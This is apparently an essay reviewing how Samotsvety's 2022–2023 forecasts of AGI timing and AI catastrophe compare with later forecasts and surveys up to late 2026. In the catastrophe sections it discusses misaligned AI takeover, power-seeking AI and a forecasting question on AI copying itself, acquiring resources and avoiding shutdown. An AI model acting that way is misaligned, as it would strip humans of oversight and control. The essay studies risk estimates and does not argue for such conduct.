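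Samotsvety's numbers are almost identical to those Metaculus had shown three months earlier. The group had based its definition on a Metaculus question, so members had presumably seen that forecast. Lifland had written in September that he gave Metaculus little weight on AI, guessing that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk. Samotsvety's forecasters were selected and had read such a report, yet their forecast nearly matched the open crowd's. Both may have been right, but it's hard to argue that the selection and study added much to this forecast. Giving the two sources a combined 63% of the weight may also count one opinion nearly twice.

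### The 10% forecast in December 2026

2026, the year in Samotsvety's "10% by 2026" forecast, is nearly over, and it is arguable whether AGI as the group defined it has arrived. The definition depends on what a system could do, so AGI could arrive without anyone running the test, and the group named no one to decide whether it had. Read literally, the definition depends partly on skills that ordinary benchmarks don't measure, such as hiding superhuman speed and breadth of knowledge from a suspicious judge. Read in spirit, it requires broad human-level ability, and most forecasters writing in 2026 still expect milestones of that kind in the future, so it is safer to say that AGI has not yet arrived.

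Either outcome would be weak evidence about the group's skill. If AGI does not arrive, the result would favor a sceptic who said 2% over the group, which said 10%, by only 0.98 to 0.90, or about 1.09 to 1. If it does arrive, the result would favor the group by five to one, but it would be a single event that both considered unlikely.

The group had given a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by now. Removing that 10% and rescaling the rest leaves a 23% chance of AGI by 2030, down from 31%, and moves the date of even odds from 2041 to about 2044. Forecasters who had learned only that four years had passed without AGI would now expect it later than they did in 2023.

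### Where later forecasts moved

By April 2026 Sentinel, the organization Sempere co-founded, had asked its forecasters when an AI system would be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming no catastrophe and no slowdown imposed by governments or companies. Their five median dates were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Sentinel published the middle one, 2031; the mean was 2036. When one reader asked for a more concrete definition, Sentinel replied that a regular newsletter needn't worry much about the exact wording. The reader answered that, depending on the definition, the date could be anything from a few years to a few centuries away. In November, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

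Sentinel's milestone is much harder to reach than Samotsvety's, so the comparison understates how far expectations have moved. But Sentinel's forecast also assumes no slowdown, which makes its dates earlier and the shift look larger.

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland now forecasts alongside Daniel Kokotajlo, came to expect AGI even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

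Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Even the project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. The project's simpler extrapolations predicted that the AI researcher would arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between several methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them use METR's estimate. That estimate covers only one company, and the true pace could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

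The same forecasters have changed direction before. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked when they expected AI to do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their dates moved later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's more cautious view, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. Tolga Bilge, who had taken part in both Samotsvety exercises, was one of FutureSearch's forecasters, so members of Samotsvety were on both sides of the disagreement.

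In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo changed his forecast partly because of new measurements and partly because he reduced the length of task such an AI must handle from three years of human work to one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had made only slight further changes, and the big change came three months later.

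The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as human labor, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

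Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, compared with Samotsvety's 63%, and moves the experts' 50% date from 2050 to around 2057. Combining medians this way is rough, but it shows that the experts' 2050 is not directly comparable with Samotsvety's 2041.

The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, though one of the forecasts is compatible with the panel's. An AI that replaces AI researchers in 2027 might still need decades to master every office job. The 35–65% forecast is harder to reconcile. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would clear most of the panel's performance bar, yet by the panel's numbers its AGI has only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Cost, commercial release and the time it takes a panel to agree might add a few years, but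 not a decade or more.

Recent evidence favors the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. The panel's own short-range forecasts also seem too slow. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate for Anthropic, so its dates may already be outdated.

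Samotsvety's 2023 forecast is consistent with both short and long AGI timelines. Interpolating between its published dates gives about a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2028 and about a one in three chance that it arrives after 2057 or never.

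## Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe

In September 2022, Samotsvety published two forecasts of AI catastrophe alongside its first forecasts of when AGI would arrive. One was for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend permanently take power from humanity. The other was for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070.

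| Question | All 11 forecasters | Five not heavily involved in effective altruism before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |

Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers before pooling. The highest odds given for a takeover were about 350 times the lowest. When a reader asked about the wide range, Lifland replied that in a few cases there were one or two outliers at each end, with the other answers fairly close together, and that a narrow range would have made him suspect people of copying each other. That is fair, but the 25% estimate is still the middle of a wide disagreement among eleven forecasters.

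The group's members were short of time and published no reasons for their numbers, but they did describe how they prepared. Most had at least read *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and they discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems would seek power over people if they had advanced capabilities, could make plans and understood their strategic position. He calls such systems APS-AI. Almost everyone in the group gave at least a 5% chance that AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. Lifland had expected a lot of skepticism.

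### Reading the conditional figures

The 38% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, and the 25% makes no such assumption. The newsletter *Future Matters* overlooked this when it first reported the numbers. It compared 25% directly with 38% and concluded that takeover made up about two thirds of the total risk from AI. Lifland pointed out the mistake. To compare the two, one first has to work out how likely a takeover is if transformative AI arrives, which the group thought 81% likely by 2100:

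P(takeover) = P(transformative AI) × P(takeover, if transformative AI)

0.25 = 0.81 × 0.31

On this basis takeover makes up 31 of the 38 points, or about four fifths of the risk.

Even the corrected comparison is rough. The takeover has to happen by 2100, while the other question sets a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe. AGI by 2070 also leaves less time to prepare than AI that arrives in the 2090s, which could raise the 38% by itself. The questions use three different terms for advanced AI, and the division assumes that no takeover could happen before AI had transformed the world. The 25% is conditional on no earlier catastrophe preventing APS-AI, and the 81% is conditional on the same for transformative AI, but the 38% requires neither condition. Dividing one pooled forecast by another also doesn't give the number the group would have reached if each member had done the division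 before the forecasts were pooled.

The five members from outside effective altruism gave transformative AI an 86% chance, slightly more than the full group did, and a takeover a 14% chance. By the same arithmetic, their implied risk if transformative AI arrives is 16%, about half the full group's 31%. This hints that they were less worried because they expected powerful AI to be less dangerous, not because they doubted it would come. The evidence is thin, since each of their figures rests on only three answers after trimming.

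The two catastrophe forecasts roughly agree. The group gave AGI by 2100 a 73% chance. If AGI after 2070 were as dangerous as AGI before then, the total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI would be 0.73 × 0.38, or 28%, slightly above the 25% for takeover alone.

### Ten times higher than Metaculus

One reader was puzzled that an estimate derived from Metaculus questions was only 2–2.5%, about a tenth of Samotsvety's. The estimates differ partly because those questions are about mass deaths, and AI could take power without killing many people. But this can hardly explain a tenfold difference, since people who expect a takeover usually expect it to be deadly.

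Lifland replied that few Metaculus forecasters had studied the subject. Another reader added that Lifland alone had been about as accurate on Metaculus as the whole crowd combined, despite spreading his effort over a huge number of questions, so a group of similar people should beat the crowd comfortably. A third argument was that forecasters who want a good score should give a lower number than they believe, because if AI kills everyone, no one will be left to lose points for having said 1%. The reader who raised this thought the effect might be minimal. Samotsvety's survey was not scored, so its forecasters had no such incentive, but they also faced no scoring penalty for exaggerating.

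None of these replies explains why the two sources agreed so closely about when AGI would arrive, which is odd if Metaculus forecasters were too careless to be trusted on risk. The more natural reading is that both groups expected AGI at about the same time but disagreed about what would happen next.

Lifland also ranked the group above superforecasters on AI risk, but below individuals with good judgment who had spent a lot of time on it, such as Carlsmith and Cotra. As evidence, he said superforecasters had given only a 16% chance of Russia invading Ukraine when he gave 45%, and had underestimated the Delta wave of COVID-19. A reader objected that anyone can find a few misses by an elite group after the fact, and that a fair test would need questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would welcome such a contest.

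### The superforecasters' much lower numbers

The best evidence on what superforecasters think comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with more than 100 experts and superforecasters. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports that the superforecasters gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and the experts gave it 6%. Elsewhere in the interview, Karger, the institute's research director, quotes these figures as if they were for AI alone, but they cover every cause, so AI's share of the superforecasters' figure must be below 1%. The two groups were proportionally closer on disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, to which the superforecasters gave a 9% chance and the experts 20%.

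Extinction is a narrower event than takeover, so these numbers should be lower than Samotsvety's. Karger also warns that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, and the true figures could be higher or lower. Still, half of Samotsvety's sixteen members are superforecasters, so people with good forecasting records can evidently disagree about AI.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about the risk from AI. Samotsvety's Molly Hickman co-wrote the resulting report. The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in effective altruism had suggested the worried experts. The two groups read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and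 the median worried expert spent 31.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments. The institute chose people who already disagreed, so the sceptics' 0.12% is not the typical superforecaster's view, and the tournament is a better guide to that view.

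The institute had four possible explanations for the gap. The first was that people hadn't engaged properly or hadn't understood each other. This looks unlikely, since each side could summarize the other's case well.

The second possible explanation was that the two groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 would bring their views closer, and the institute asked everyone to look for questions whose answers would do this. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups. The sceptics thought such a finding about 1% likely, but said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would be reassured if no evaluator had reached that conclusion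 by 2030.

The institute found more support for the third explanation, different long-term expectations. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people on more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups' estimates of the risk this century differed by a factor of more than 150, but their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. Over that period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40%.

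The fourth explanation was that the two groups had different general outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

One commenter on the study suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to argue at length because they can't point to precedent. Another replied that this was probably true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade smart people with good records is probably no exception. Samotsvety is a partial counterexample, since its members also had good records, read one of the longest of these arguments and mostly took it seriously. But because of how the group recruits, they are far from a random sample of good forecasters.

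Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did is also relevant to the chance of catastrophe, although it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. The sceptics' low estimate of the risk this century depends partly on a slow handover of power to AI, and people who underestimated progress over the last 18 months may also underestimate how quickly that handover will happen.

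### What Sempere and Yagudin think

The group's pooled forecasts don't show its founders' individual views, and Sempere's estimate was well below the group's. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) agreed that the risk was important but objected to estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was around 10%. He gave about a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would become possible and affordable by 2070, which implies a risk of doom of roughly 25% if it does. The 40% is surprisingly low, since even the lowest of eight AGI forecasts the group published a day later was 44% by 2050, although those were for a different kind of system.

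Part of the disagreement is about how many things have to go wrong. If a catastrophe requires six steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the total chance is 26%. For the total to reach 80%, each step would need a chance of about 96%. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks catastrophe is very likely, argues that breaking the problem up like this biases the answer downwards. Others add that there are many separate routes to disaster. Sempere thought we should give some weight to Soares's view and some to the simpler possibility that the answer is low because many things really do have to happen.

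Sempere also distrusted the concepts. People developed many of the classic arguments in the 2000s while imagining AI quite unlike today's, and it isn't obvious which of their worries carry over. An argument that sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous also doesn't say when the danger begins, and milder versions might appear earlier, while people can still respond. A forecaster can allow for such doubts with a calculation that Sempere suggested the group use:

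P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe, if sound) + P(argument unsound) × P(catastrophe, if unsound)

For example, suppose a detailed argument gives a 35% chance of catastrophe, but a forecaster thinks its concepts are only 50% likely to hold up and would estimate 5% if they don't. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 20%.

Sempere found one objection especially powerful. A small, clever community has spent years developing the case for AI risk, but no comparable group has developed the case against it, because people who find the idea silly work on other things. A Samotsvety colleague compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders outnumber full-time critics and so always seem to have better answers. The colleague added that this imbalance doesn't make a view wrong, since defenders of evolution had a similar advantage over creationists.

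A critic answered that people had by then argued about AI risk long enough to find most of the good points on both sides. The critic also thought modern AI makes the danger worse, because developers don't understand what goes on inside the systems they train. Another reader, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, said people like them had already discounted for these worries. Sempere's point seems to justify some discount, but it doesn't show how large the discount should be, and it would apply equally if the danger were real. He acknowledged that it might have left him unable to learn from other people's arguments.

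Yagudin forecast anonymously in the 2022 survey and contributed only comments to the group's 2024 survey, so neither gives a number under his name. In the discussion of the 2022 forecasts, he wrote that a result from a survey of language-processing researchers had moved him somewhat away from short timelines and high risk. Lifland personally put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 35%, and could imagine settling anywhere from 10% to 90% after more thought.

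### A million deaths within ten years

In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) estimated how likely various causes were to kill more than a million people directly in any single year of the next ten. Six of the seven participants gave an answer for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The pooled estimate was 9.7%. This time the group included the highest and lowest answers, and dropping them would have given 11%. The group's estimates for other causes were 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic and 21% for "the unexpected".

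One forecaster did publish a calculation. They gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and 20% if it doesn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This estimate matches the highest of the six answers, and nearly a third of it comes from misuse of AI or wars fought with it in futures without superintelligence. Another forecaster wrote that they wavered between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about polling themselves and taking the geometric mean. That would give about 2%, which is also one of the six answers.

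The causes overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some disasters more than once. For example, a disaster caused by using an AI-invented biological weapon in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. One forecaster wasn't sure whether wars caused by AI belonged under AI, which may explain some of the spread in the estimates.

The group's 25% and 10% estimates are for different questions, so they don't show that its estimate fell. The newer question's threshold of a million deaths is about one person in 8,000, far short of an existential catastrophe, and a takeover could in principle kill fewer. The 2022 question covered 78 years instead of ten, and included only misaligned AI. Only four of the seven forecasters behind the newer estimate had taken part in 2022. The newer forecast also involved less work. In the discussion of *How likely are various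 precursors of existential risk*, the version posted on the EA Forum, someone replied that it was "pretty casual" and that it was easy to imagine a version with ten or a hundred times the effort. As of May 2026, the group's blog, which lists Sempere as the author of every post, had nothing newer.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates from other forecasters vary at least as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

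| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, these experts thought mass deaths by 2100 were less likely than Samotsvety had thought a takeover was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption, experts gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. The institute also launched a dashboard of forecasts of such risks by several leading AI models, updated almost in real time. The models were presumably trained on the same arguments and forecasts that people have read, so any agreement between their forecasts and people's would be weak confirmation.

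Some prominent individuals give much higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. These are personal opinions from people who became known partly for expressing them, and nobody has pooled them or checked them against a forecasting record.

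In a June 2026 survey, researchers from the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. According to University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the experts thought 18 of these risks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others, so the results are less alarming than they first look.

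In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 5% chance that a cyberattack or cyber campaign would cause at least $78 billion in damage within a year. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance over four years would be nearly one in five, and such an attack would not have to kill anyone. The forecasters also gave a 14% chance of damage above $15 billion, with individual forecasts ranging from 5% to 25%, and cited three email worms from the early 2000s as precedents. The $15 billion question closes on 20 April 2027.
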